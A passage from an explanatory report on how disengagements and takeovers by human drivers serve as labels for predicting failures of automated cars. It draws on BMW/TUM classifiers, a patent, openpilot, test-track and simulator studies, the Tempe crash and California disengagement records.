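where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, an observation took 0.8 seconds, a catastrophe came up once in 166 observations, and 120 catastrophes were enough, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

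Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes, which would lower $\rho$, or calling a person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The second option requires an algorithm that decides when to call, and they point out that this algorithm must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

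## Warnings trained on takeover logs from cars on public roads

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) trained a system to warn of upcoming disengagements, using a log of disengagements on public roads from the car maker BMW. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the data and methods behind several papers Kuhn wrote with Hofbauer, Petrovic and Steinbach.

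### Ten-second clips from BMW test drives

BMW's development vehicles drove themselves on city streets and highways near Munich, in weather that included snow and fog. Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from six months of recordings and kept the ten seconds before each one. He then drew the same number of ten-second clips at random from uninterrupted driving. The 5,098 clips total 14.2 hours, which is why *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes its data as 14 hours of autonomous driving, although the test drives took months.

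The training procedure treats the car as a black box, so it would work with any automated vehicle:

1. Cut each clip into overlapping three-second windows, each starting a tenth of a second after the last.
2. Label every window "failure" if its clip ended in a disengagement, and "success" otherwise.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window.
4. Average the classifier's outputs over the last three seconds to remove brief spikes.

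The earliest window in a failure clip ends seven seconds before the disengagement, so this test cannot show a lead time longer than seven seconds.

Kuhn trained one classifier on the vehicle's state, meaning its speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration. It is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Another classifier uses the differences between front-camera images taken one second apart, which highlight moving objects and remove most of the unchanging road.

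In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021) trained another LSTM on more than 2,600 disengagements. It takes as input the path that the car plans to drive over the next three seconds, which the software recalculates ten times a second. Successive plans mostly overlap in calm driving but often diverge before a disengagement, as when a car repeatedly planned a left lane change that it never made. Kuhn's measure of how sharply the planned path bends averaged about 25° in calm clips and more than 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement.

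"Late fusion" means that each classifier makes its own prediction and the system averages the results.

| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three, averaged | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The planned path was more informative than the vehicle's state when the disengagement was at least three seconds away. In the last three seconds, the state was slightly more informative, because by then the car had often started to brake or swerve.

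The reported accuracy of warnings seven seconds ahead rose as the researchers added inputs. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 80% using state data and the number of detected objects. The late-fusion paper combined state and camera data and reported more than 85%, with a false-positive rate of 20%. Kuhn's dissertation used all three inputs and reported over 86%, with a false-positive rate below 15%. Intelligent Transport's *AI safety system offers autonomous vehicle drivers seven seconds warning* (2021) repeated the 85% figure but omitted the false-positive rate.

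### What the BMW classifiers learned to recognise

The BMW labels combine two kinds of disengagement. Safety drivers disengaged the system when they considered a situation too dangerous or complex, and the system disengaged itself when it violated a safety requirement. Kuhn labelled both as failures and left separating them to future work. He considers the drivers' disengagements more critical for safety, since the car would otherwise have kept driving itself.

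The share of disengagements that drivers initiate affects what the classifiers learn. In California's 2022 and 2023 reports, drivers initiated an average of 86% of disengagements, some of them out of caution, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). If BMW's mix was similar, the classifiers mostly learned to predict drivers' decisions. From the remaining cases, they would have learned to predict when the car's own safety checks fail.

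Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash, but uses disengagements because crashes are so rare. His test counts a warning as correct if a disengagement followed, whether or not the driver needed to intervene.

Kuhn concludes that the state classifier had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. Cars drove more slowly in failure clips than in calm ones. The calm clips it classified correctly had almost twice the average speed of those it wrongly flagged, and the failure clips it missed were over 50% faster than those it caught. For the camera classifier, he produced heat maps of the image regions that most influenced its output. In the examples he shows, these included cars ahead, traffic lights and a crane at a construction site.

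This suggests that the classifiers partly learned to recognise the kind of place where disengagements happen. The calm clips came from all kinds of driving, including highways, so a classifier could have scored well just by recognising slow traffic at busy junctions. That would also explain why the combined warning was nearly as accurate seven seconds ahead as at the end. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 metres in seven seconds. A junction is visible from that distance, but a pedestrian who will step into the road may not have appeared yet, and Kuhn points out that such events can be entirely unpredictable. A harder test would compare each disengagement with uneventful drives through the same junction.

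A warning about difficult places can still be useful, because a car could slow down before reaching them. But it works only for places that resemble those in the log. TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, says the system can recognise only situations it has seen before.

Kuhn also compared his classifiers with Fridman and colleagues' method for predicting disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot on highways. The method trains a separate network to steer and warns when its steering differs from the car's. It had reached 90% accuracy five seconds ahead on Fridman and colleagues' own data, but Kuhn's version had an AUC of only 0.578 on the BMW data, little better than guessing. Kuhn attributes the difference to his use of recorded failures. That is a real advantage, but the test also favours his classifiers because it scores them on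 the kind of label they were trained on. Liu and colleagues' overlap scores favoured their method for the same reason.

### How many warnings would precede a takeover

Half of Kuhn's test clips ended in a disengagement, whereas on an ordinary test drive very few ten-second periods do. This makes a large difference to how often a warning is right. If $\pi$ is the share of windows that a takeover follows, $s$ the share of those windows that trigger a warning, and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the share of warnings followed by a takeover is

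$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The late-fusion paper reports its 85% alongside a false-positive rate, so the natural reading is $s = 0.85$ and $f = 0.2$. Suppose a takeover follows 1 in 100 windows. Then 100 of every 10,000 windows precede a takeover, and the system warns in 85 of them. It also warns in 1,980 of the other 9,900. So 85 of the 2,065 warnings, or about 4%, precede a takeover.

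| Windows followed by a takeover | Warnings followed by a takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1% |
| 1 in 12,000 | 0.035% |

With three-second windows that don't overlap, 1 in 100 means 12 takeovers an hour, which would be a very immature car's rate. The system would produce about 238 false warnings an hour, or one every 15 seconds. In practice, many of these would merge into fewer, longer warnings because neighbouring windows look alike. The last row means one takeover every ten hours. The warning system therefore becomes less precise as the car improves, even if its error rates stay the same.

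Kuhn's later figures are only slightly better. In the 1-in-100 case, 5.5% of warnings would precede a takeover if the system caught 86% of takeovers and had a false-positive rate of 15%. For half the warnings to precede a takeover, a system that catches 85% would need a false-positive rate below 0.9%. A developer could get closer to that rate by raising the warning threshold, but the system would miss more takeovers.

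These figures count takeovers, and only some takeovers prevent harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 moments, 80 of 380 interventions were necessary. If the same proportion held here, and the system were equally likely to warn before necessary and needless takeovers, fewer than 1% of its warnings would precede a takeover that prevented harm.

Whether such a low rate is acceptable depends on what a warning does. A driver who hears an alarm every 15 seconds will soon ignore it. Kuhn suggests that the car could instead drive more cautiously when the predicted probability of failure is high. False alarms would then slow the car, noticeably so if it drove cautiously in a fifth of all harmless windows.

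### Separating the takeover from its cause

A developer can also remove some irrelevant disengagements before training and train the model to predict what caused the rest. *Disengagement prediction for vehicles* (2024), US patent 11966230, describes a model that estimates the probability that a safety driver will take control and, for each nearby object, the probability that it is involved in the disengagement. The input is a series of overhead maps showing road users as boxes, along with information such as their speed, acceleration and indicator lights.

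The method in the patent discards disengagements that no object caused, such as software crashes and errors in the car's estimate of its own position, before training. This would keep a software crash from being labeled as danger, which could happen with the BMW labels. The remaining events include takeovers by safety drivers, calls to remote operators, and cases where the vehicle got stuck. The model can sort predicted disengagements into types such as another car cutting in, a cyclist, or a failure to make progress.

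The object output could help engineers check labels. If the model attributes a takeover to a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on a collision course. The output would also allow the car to leave more room around the cyclist.

The patent treats only the moment of disengagement as a positive example. It labels the few seconds before it as "hard negatives", which are negative examples that closely resemble positive ones. Kuhn does the opposite, so a window two seconds before a takeover would count as a failure in the BMW data but not in the patent's. Both label a window by how close it is to the takeover, regardless of when the danger began. Training on the BMW labels encourages early warnings, while training on the patent's labels teaches the model to identify when the driver acts.

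The patent also describes a way to reduce false positives. The system groups similar cases in which the model predicted a disengagement and none occurred. If a group is large enough, its cases go back into training as negative examples. This makes sense for cases such as a car leaving its lane to park on the other side of the road, where a collision is unlikely. But a large group could also consist of hazards that drivers regularly fail to notice and that rarely end in a crash. Retraining would then teach the model to ignore them, so someone should check whether each group is harmless.

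The patent also proposes using the model in simulation, where a test drive could fail if the predicted probability of a disengagement is too high. A simulator has no driver who might take over, so a learned prediction is an obvious substitute. However, like the robot warnings described earlier, the model would need new takeover data as the driving policy changed. The patent gives no test results, so it does not establish how well these uses work.

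### Using the gap between a model and a human driver

Failure labels can also come from recordings of human driving, without any takeovers. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) compared what people did while driving in Switzerland with what an automated driving model would have done. They divided about 150,000 sequences into three equal sets. They trained the driving model on one, recorded its errors on the second to train the failure predictor, and tested both on the third. The failure predictor needed separate data because the driving model makes unusually few errors on its own training set.

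If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the person's steering angle and speed, and $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ are the model's, a failure occurs at time $t$ when

$$|A_t - \bar A_t| \ge T_a \quad \text{or} \quad |S_t - \bar S_t| \ge T_s.$$

The developer chooses the thresholds $T_a$ and $T_s$. Hecker and colleagues mapped failures with settings from 5° and 2 km/h up to 10° and 5 km/h. A scene counts as "hazardous" if a failure occurs at any time in the next two seconds.

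These labels avoid some of the problems with takeovers. Nobody has to decide when to intervene, so an observer's reaction time and tolerance don't affect the labels. Every moment of driving also gets a label. But the gap measures how much the model differs from a human driver, and many differences are harmless. The driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver was going. If the person turned left and the model would have turned right, the scene counted as hazardous even if both turns were safe.

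The opposite error can occur with the hidden cyclist. If a driving model with a roof sensor detects her behind the parked van and slows down, while the person drives on without seeing her, the speeds differ by more than the threshold. The model's correct response then counts as a failure, although a model that also missed her would count as safe.

### Predicting hard braking in openpilot

Human driving can also supply labels for a collision warning. The company comma makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on a device attached to the windscreen of an ordinary car. Since release 0.8.10, its forward collision warning has used a prediction of whether a human would be likely to brake hard in the next few seconds. Comma adopted this method because it worked better than measuring the distance to obstacles with radar.

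On radar, a stationary car and a manhole cover look the same, so the old system needed a camera to confirm that there was a car ahead. It also needed special rules to prevent false alarms when the car in front was leaving the lane, because a human driver may accelerate towards that car while the radar still detects an obstacle. A model trained on human driving can learn to handle this case from examples. It can also anticipate braking for things that radar may not detect, such as a deer crossing the road. The warning works even when openpilot isn't driving.

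Hard braking is probably a better danger label than a takeover. It is unpleasant and can cause a rear-end collision, so drivers have a reason to avoid it unless they think the risk is serious. In the theory section's model of the supervisor, this means a high penalty $k$ for acting, which rules out most interventions made for comfort. Ordinary driving also provides examples, so no one has to supervise an automated system to collect them.

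Predicting a reaction a few seconds ahead also lets the model learn about dangers the driver hasn't noticed yet. If a cyclist rides out from behind a van and the driver brakes hard, the seconds before she appeared also count as leading up to hard braking. A model with the right sensor data could learn that a cyclist moving behind a van often leads to an emergency stop. It would then warn before a human was alarmed, even though it was trained to predict human reactions. With only a windscreen camera, it would have to rely on indirect cues, such as a gap between parked vehicles.

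This works only if the driver eventually reacts, because a hazard that nobody reacts to adds no positive example. If the driver brakes, the data doesn't show whether a collision would have happened otherwise. Takeovers have the same two limitations.

Newer openpilot releases use similar predictions to control the car. A feature called Gas Gating predicts when a human would press the accelerator or brake, and stops the car from accelerating where a human wouldn't, such as when approaching a traffic light. When this happens, the path on the screen fades to grey. In "experimental mode", introduced in *openpilot 0.9.0*, the path instead shows whether the driving model outputs acceleration or braking. Neither display gives the driver a probability of harm. One user-built version shows an alert level as a moving ball, and the lowest level is meant to correspond to less than one disengagement every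 ten minutes.

### Takeovers as evidence of attention

The driver-monitoring system in *openpilot 0.9.0* uses interventions as labels of the driver's readiness to take over, not of impending harm. Its model judges readiness from video of the driver. Labelling such video by hand is expensive, but the software already logs every time a driver disengages it or overrides its controls. The developers therefore trained the model to predict from the driver's appearance whether an intervention would follow within a set time, and counted an intervention as evidence that the driver was ready. For examples of drivers who were not ready, they used video from parked cars, on the assumption that people pay much less attention to the road when parked.

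The resulting model detected distraction very well, including subtle cases that the previous system missed. But it also flagged some relaxed drivers who were watching the road with their heads tilted. These drivers were typically on open highways, where long periods pass without intervention, and the model had learned to associate their posture with not being ready.

A takeover predictor that uses only road data can make the reverse mistake and treat a lack of takeovers by inattentive drivers on quiet highways as a sign of safety. Video of the driver could help a developer detect this, but only if the developer doesn't infer attention from the takeovers themselves.

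The openpilot developers hand-labelled a handful of images of drivers the model had flagged as distracted. They then trained a helper model to distinguish relaxed drivers from distracted ones and used it to regenerate the labels for the large dataset. The released version detected 15% more distractions without additional false positives.

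## Studies of when people take over and when they fail to

The accuracy of a takeover label depends on the person who produces it. That person can miss a danger, with probability $m(x)$ in the notation of the theory section, or raise a false alarm, with probability $f(x)$. Researchers can't determine either probability from ordinary logs. They can estimate them better by watching drivers on public roads, asking drivers for their reasons, or staging situations in which the researchers control what the car will do.

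### Takeovers in everyday driving

Most takeovers by ordinary drivers have to do with where they are going. Wang and Zhou sorted their 16,446 takeovers by what was happening on the road:

| Scene | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 15.7% |
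| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

Takeovers to stop at lights and signs are hard to classify. Wang and Zhou set them aside as planned manoeuvres, but also describe the stops as beyond the system's capabilities. A car that can't recognise a red light may drive through it if nobody brakes, so such a takeover can be both routine and necessary. The classification is also uncertain. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time.

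Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 events for takeovers near a hazard, using nine indicators such as less than two seconds to a collision or braking harder than 5 m/s². They then reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 43% of these the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, in 16% the road curved sharply, and in 11% another vehicle cut in.

The 749 cases make up 13% of the screened takeovers and under 5% of the whole dataset, but neither figure measures how often there was danger. Four of the indicators are designed to pick out roughly the most extreme 2% of values. All but one cover only the seconds after the switch-off, so they partly measure how the driver reacted. The safety-critical set can therefore include hard braking for no reason and may miss early, gentle braking for a real hazard.

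*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a much higher share using a broader definition. The researchers annotated 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", or about 46 for every 100 disengagements. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* describes these as situations that could theoretically result in a crash. *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted before the situation developed in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in another 4.5%, and that none reacted late or missed the situation.

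That zero is weak evidence of good supervision, because the researchers started from disengagements. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car passed it safely, the researchers had no disengagement to annotate. The anticipatory takeovers are also hard to use as danger labels, because the driver acted before anything had gone wrong. A model trained on them would mostly learn which places make drivers cautious.

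Wang and Zhou found signs that drivers respond to how the car behaves as well as to how close a collision is. They measured looming, the closing speed $c$ divided by the gap $s$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{c}{s}.$$

A gap that would close in ten seconds has a looming of 0.1 per second. From drivers' braking after 822 takeovers, Wang and Zhou built a model of how people typically brake. They started this model from the car's actual state one second earlier and compared the results:

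$$D = \max(0,\ \Lambda_{\text{car}} - \Lambda_{\text{human}}).$$

The excess looming $D$ is large when the car brakes less than a person would have. Wang and Zhou examined 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the car ahead, 308 of which led to a disengagement within three seconds. Among moments with similar speed and looming, each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming went with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second.

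This fits a supervisor who compares the car's driving with their own, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model. But the effect is small, since adding excess looming to the other measurements raised the AUC for predicting disengagements from 0.756 to 0.765. Some of the effect could also reflect real danger, because a car that brakes too little may be more dangerous than its current looming suggests.

Danger also often peaks after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time left to a collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The frames before a takeover, which developers usually label as dangerous, can therefore look milder than those that follow. This doesn't show that the takeovers came too late, because braking takes time to work.

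### The reasons drivers give

In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and sorted their reasons for disengaging into 35 categories. A program counted a mention whenever a word for the reason appeared within ten words of a word for disengaging. The table lists some of the categories.

| Reason | Mentions |
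|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
| Objects and events the car might not handle | 149 |
| Expecting the automation to fail | 138 |
| Merges, splits and ramps | 87 |
| Heavy or complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| Passengers' discomfort | 28 |
| Enjoyment of driving | 17 |
| Frustration and stress | 17 |
| Avoiding other drivers' confusion or anger | 12 |

These numbers count how often participants mentioned each reason for taking over, not how often they took over for that reason. One talkative driver could add many mentions, and some categories include cases in which the car switched itself off. Nordhoff recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. With this background, they may know the system better than most drivers do.

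The interviews show that what alarms a driver can differ from what the driver considers dangerous. One driver who had taken over before a turn recalled a passenger saying, "Yeah, it would have turned, but it looked scary." Another switched the system off near a woman walking her dog because a clumsy turn in front of her would have been embarrassing. A third said most of their disengagements came from concern about how the car's creeping would make other drivers feel. Nordhoff concludes that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary.

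Professional test drivers also take over when they only suspect a problem. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), an analysis of company reports, attributes more than 80% of disengagements to drivers feeling uncomfortable or taking over as a precaution.

### Attentive drivers who hit the obstacle

Researchers can count missed dangers directly by staging a failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes of reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the experiments where the automation did nothing to avoid the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at it. With so few drivers, the true rate for this situation could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

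Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. The car followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h while a hidden safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The obstacle first came into view when the car was about 11 seconds away, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared when the car was about three seconds away. The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limitations and gave objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene.

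Whether drivers expected the car to handle the obstacle mattered more than whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. All 21 drivers who crashed had reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, as had 25 who didn't crash. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a follow-up in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

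Drivers rated their trust only after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain the crash. The differences in timing are harder to explain this way. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same point, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that put the high-trust driver about 16 metres closer to the obstacle when steering began.

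About half of the drivers who crashed steered too late. The others neither steered nor braked, so a log would contain no takeover for them. Of the 30 drivers who faced the stationary car (an inflatable one), 8 hit it, nearly the same share as hit the garbage bag. Some drivers may have thought the bag harmless, but that would not explain the crashes into the car.

In these misses, unlike the case of the cyclist behind the parked van, the drivers could see the obstacle. They were wrong about what the car would do, so giving them the roof sensor's view would not have helped.

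People also react later when they supervise a car than when they drive it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, with automation than without. Labels from manual driving, such as openpilot's predictions of hard braking, may therefore mark a hazard earlier than takeovers do.

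### Interrupting a car that was right

Measuring false alarms requires the opposite experiment, in which the car handles the hazard correctly and researchers count how many people intervene anyway. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), drivers followed another vehicle along a test track at about 45 mph until a cardboard box appeared in their lane. Their car, which an experimenter controlled from the back seat, either braked to a stop about nine metres short of the box or steered around it. Two of the 34 drivers (6%) intervened.

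Safety drivers would probably interrupt more often than these participants did. The researchers had told participants that they didn't need to watch the road in this mode, and participants knew that the person behind them had a second set of controls. Waymo trained its drivers to take the wheel whenever they had any doubt about safety. *Do you trust me?* also cites two simulator studies with higher rates. In one, drivers intervened in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases when the car braked for a vehicle cutting in. In the other, more than half of drivers intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state.

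If a car rarely fails, most takeovers can be unnecessary even when drivers interrupt only 6% of its correct manoeuvres. Suppose it handles 100 obstacles correctly for each one it fails to notice, and drivers catch 72% of the failures, as on the Swedish test track. About 89% of the takeovers would then be unnecessary.

An unnecessary takeover can also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In the simulated braking manoeuvres, some interventions led to collisions that the car would have avoided if the person had left it alone. A developer who marks every crash as a danger the car failed to handle would mislabel these collisions.

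### How long people take when the system asks

Most research on reaction times measures how long drivers take to steer or brake after the car sounds an alarm or shows a message asking them to take over. These times don't show how quickly people notice a danger on their own, because the request tells them that something is wrong.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. One analysis of 520 cases found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from another analysis, which covered 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. They warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

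The table shows some of the averages they collected. The standard deviation measures how much individual times varied.

| Situation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, no other task | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, phone conversation | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Young drivers, reading, low urgency | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
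| Older drivers, reading, low urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the average understates how long some drivers need. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with three seconds' warning to 3.47 seconds with eleven.

Developers who move a label earlier by a fixed interval assume a typical response delay. Purely random variation in that delay would make the label's start less precise but leave it right on average. Heavy traffic, however, lengthened responses by nearly a second in the table's first comparison, so an interval that suits an empty road would start the label too late in dense traffic, where a warning has less room for error.

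A takeover request also changes what a missing takeover means, because if the driver ignores the alarm, the log at least contains the alarm and a reviewer can check what happened.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The safety driver, whom the report calls the operator, had been working in the car for about 19 minutes.

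Video from inside the car shows the safety driver looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. The broadcaster KQED, citing the preliminary findings, reported that she braked only after the impact.

The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Uber had disabled emergency braking during computer-controlled driving to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the driver to notice hazards without an alert from the system.

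At the speed of impact, a vehicle travels about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds and 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds. A label placed at the takeover would therefore mark a moment too late for any warning to help. Moving it 1.5 seconds earlier, as Sa and colleagues did for their sandwich robot, would still leave the first four seconds after detection outside the label. The developer could mark those seconds as dangerous only because the crash prompted an investigation. If the pedestrian had stepped back in time, the drive might have looked uneventful in the log.

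The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's supervision. Managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did, and the company had removed the second operator from the car. Such decisions affect how many dangers go unlabelled, even with the same cars and roads.

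### How the driver's state affects the label

Harm that would follow without an intervention depends on the car and the road. It doesn't depend on whether the person in the driver's seat is tired. If $z$ describes the driver's state, the probability of a takeover becomes

$$a(x,z) = (1-m(x,z))\,d(x) + f(x,z)\,(1-d(x)).$$

If $x$ contains everything relevant about the car and the road, the danger $d(x)$ does not depend on the driver's state $z$. Any difference between a rested driver's takeovers and a tired driver's in the same scene must then come from their errors. In practice the recording is incomplete, and a driver's widened eyes may indicate a hazard that the cameras missed.

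In the test-track study, 46% of high-trust drivers crashed and no low-trust drivers did. If those rates held for a company's safety drivers, raising the proportion with high trust from one third to two thirds would double the share of dangers they miss, from about 15% to about 30%. A car that performs well could cause this rise in trust by itself, because reliable automation gives people reason to trust it.

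Some systems predict takeover behaviour from data about the driver. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) used data from 17 young adults in a simple driving simulator with a steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor. The participants talked, used their phones, read or solved arithmetic problems while the car drove. Each experienced 45 events: 18 correct alarms, 18 false alarms, and 9 failures with no alarm.

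Pakdamanian and colleagues used a small neural network to predict whether a driver would take over, how quickly, and how well, based on the ten seconds before each event. Its inputs included gaze, pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance, answers to a stress questionnaire, and the car's speed and distance to the hazard. They report accuracies of 96% for whether the driver would take over, 93% for response speed, and 83% for response quality.

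*DeepTake* counted a takeover after a false alarm the same as one after a correct alarm, so it predicts what the driver will do, whether or not there is any danger. Its developers intended this, because a car could use the prediction to decide whether a driver is ready. They did not report how much of the accuracy came from the driver's signals and how much from the car's, and they caution that the results may not carry over to real roads.

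A person's responses can also change within a single takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers' control in the first seconds after a handover with three limits: noisy perception of distance, extra sensitivity to fast-approaching objects, and delayed action. The noise grows with distance up to a maximum. In a study with 41 drivers, a version of the model that kept updating these limits from each driver's actions anticipated hazardous takeovers earlier than versions with fixed limits. The updated limits also tracked the drivers' eye movements, which suggests that they reflected real changes in perception.

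There is less evidence about robot operators, some of whom wait to see whether a stuck robot will free itself. A safety driver who waited that long would often intervene too late, so takeover rates from one kind of supervision do not reliably predict rates from the other.

### Which errors look random and which look systematic

An error with a clear cause can still appear random in a model's training data if the data doesn't record the cause. For example, the road camera doesn't show a nervous passenger or a driver's phone. If either is equally common in every kind of scene, the errors it causes form no pattern that the model could learn from the video.

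Variation in reaction time under the same conditions is the error most likely to be random, and averaging over many takeovers should remove much of it. Accidental disengagements may not be random. One of Nordhoff's participants explained that holding the wheel while the car jerks it can switch the system off, so these accidents would be more common in scenes where the car steers roughly, and a model could learn that pattern.

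Takeovers for turns, merges and stops are clearly systematic, because the road layout predicts them. So are late responses in heavy traffic.

Misplaced trust is probably the most harmful source of systematic error in takeover labels. People learn to trust a car in the scenes it usually handles well, so they may be least prepared when it fails in one of them. The training data would then include many hours of similar scenes without a takeover, and the few failures among them would be labeled "safe" unless they ended in a crash. The test-track results fit this explanation, but each driver faced only one failure. Testing the explanation would require staging failures for the same drivers in scenes where they trust the car to different degrees.

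## Official disengagement records and simulations of what would have followed

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements. Much of the published research on takeovers relies on these reports. They cover millions of miles driven in real traffic, but each company decided which events to report, and the reports could not show what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Google, and later Waymo, tried to find that out by simulation.

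### What companies had to report

The old rule defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. A company did not have to report that a driver had switched the system off to park or to spare a passenger discomfort.

The second situation involves a counterfactual judgement about whether safety *required* the takeover, and the rule included no method for making it. State officials also described the requirement more loosely than the legal text did. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) refers to safety drivers taking control because of a technology failure or "other concern". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules adopted in 2026, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine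 and precautionary ones. A company that followed the legal text and one that followed this description could have filed very different reports about the same drives.

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads. These reports left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states, and systems that need constant human supervision. They also left out all driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service, so driving dropped out of the record once a company moved it from testing to deployment. The California DMV cautioned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

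### What researchers found in the reports

The filings for 2018 show why it was a mistake to compare the companies, as many people did. Uber reported 70,165 disengagements in about 27,000 miles, Apple 69,510 in about 80,000 miles, and Waymo 114 in about 1.27 million miles. Uber's rate was nearly 30,000 times Waymo's. Waymo's cars were probably better, but no plausible difference in driving explains a gap that large, and the companies were counting different things.

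Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, had already described the data as fragmented and partly blamed the regulations. The same problem affects any attempt to relate disengagements to crashes. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1.1 million miles, or one accident for every 127 disengagements. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, covered a longer period, with 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes over 3.7 million miles, or one crash for every 1,289 disengagements.

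| | Banerjee and colleagues | Boggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per crash | 127 | 1,289 |
| Miles per crash | 26,600 | 29,600 |
| Miles per disengagement | 210 | 23 |

The crash rate hardly changed between the two datasets, while the disengagement rate rose ninefold. Uber's and Apple's filings for 2018 account for 87% of the larger disengagement total. An estimate of crashes in the second dataset based on the first dataset's ratio of crashes to disengagements would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

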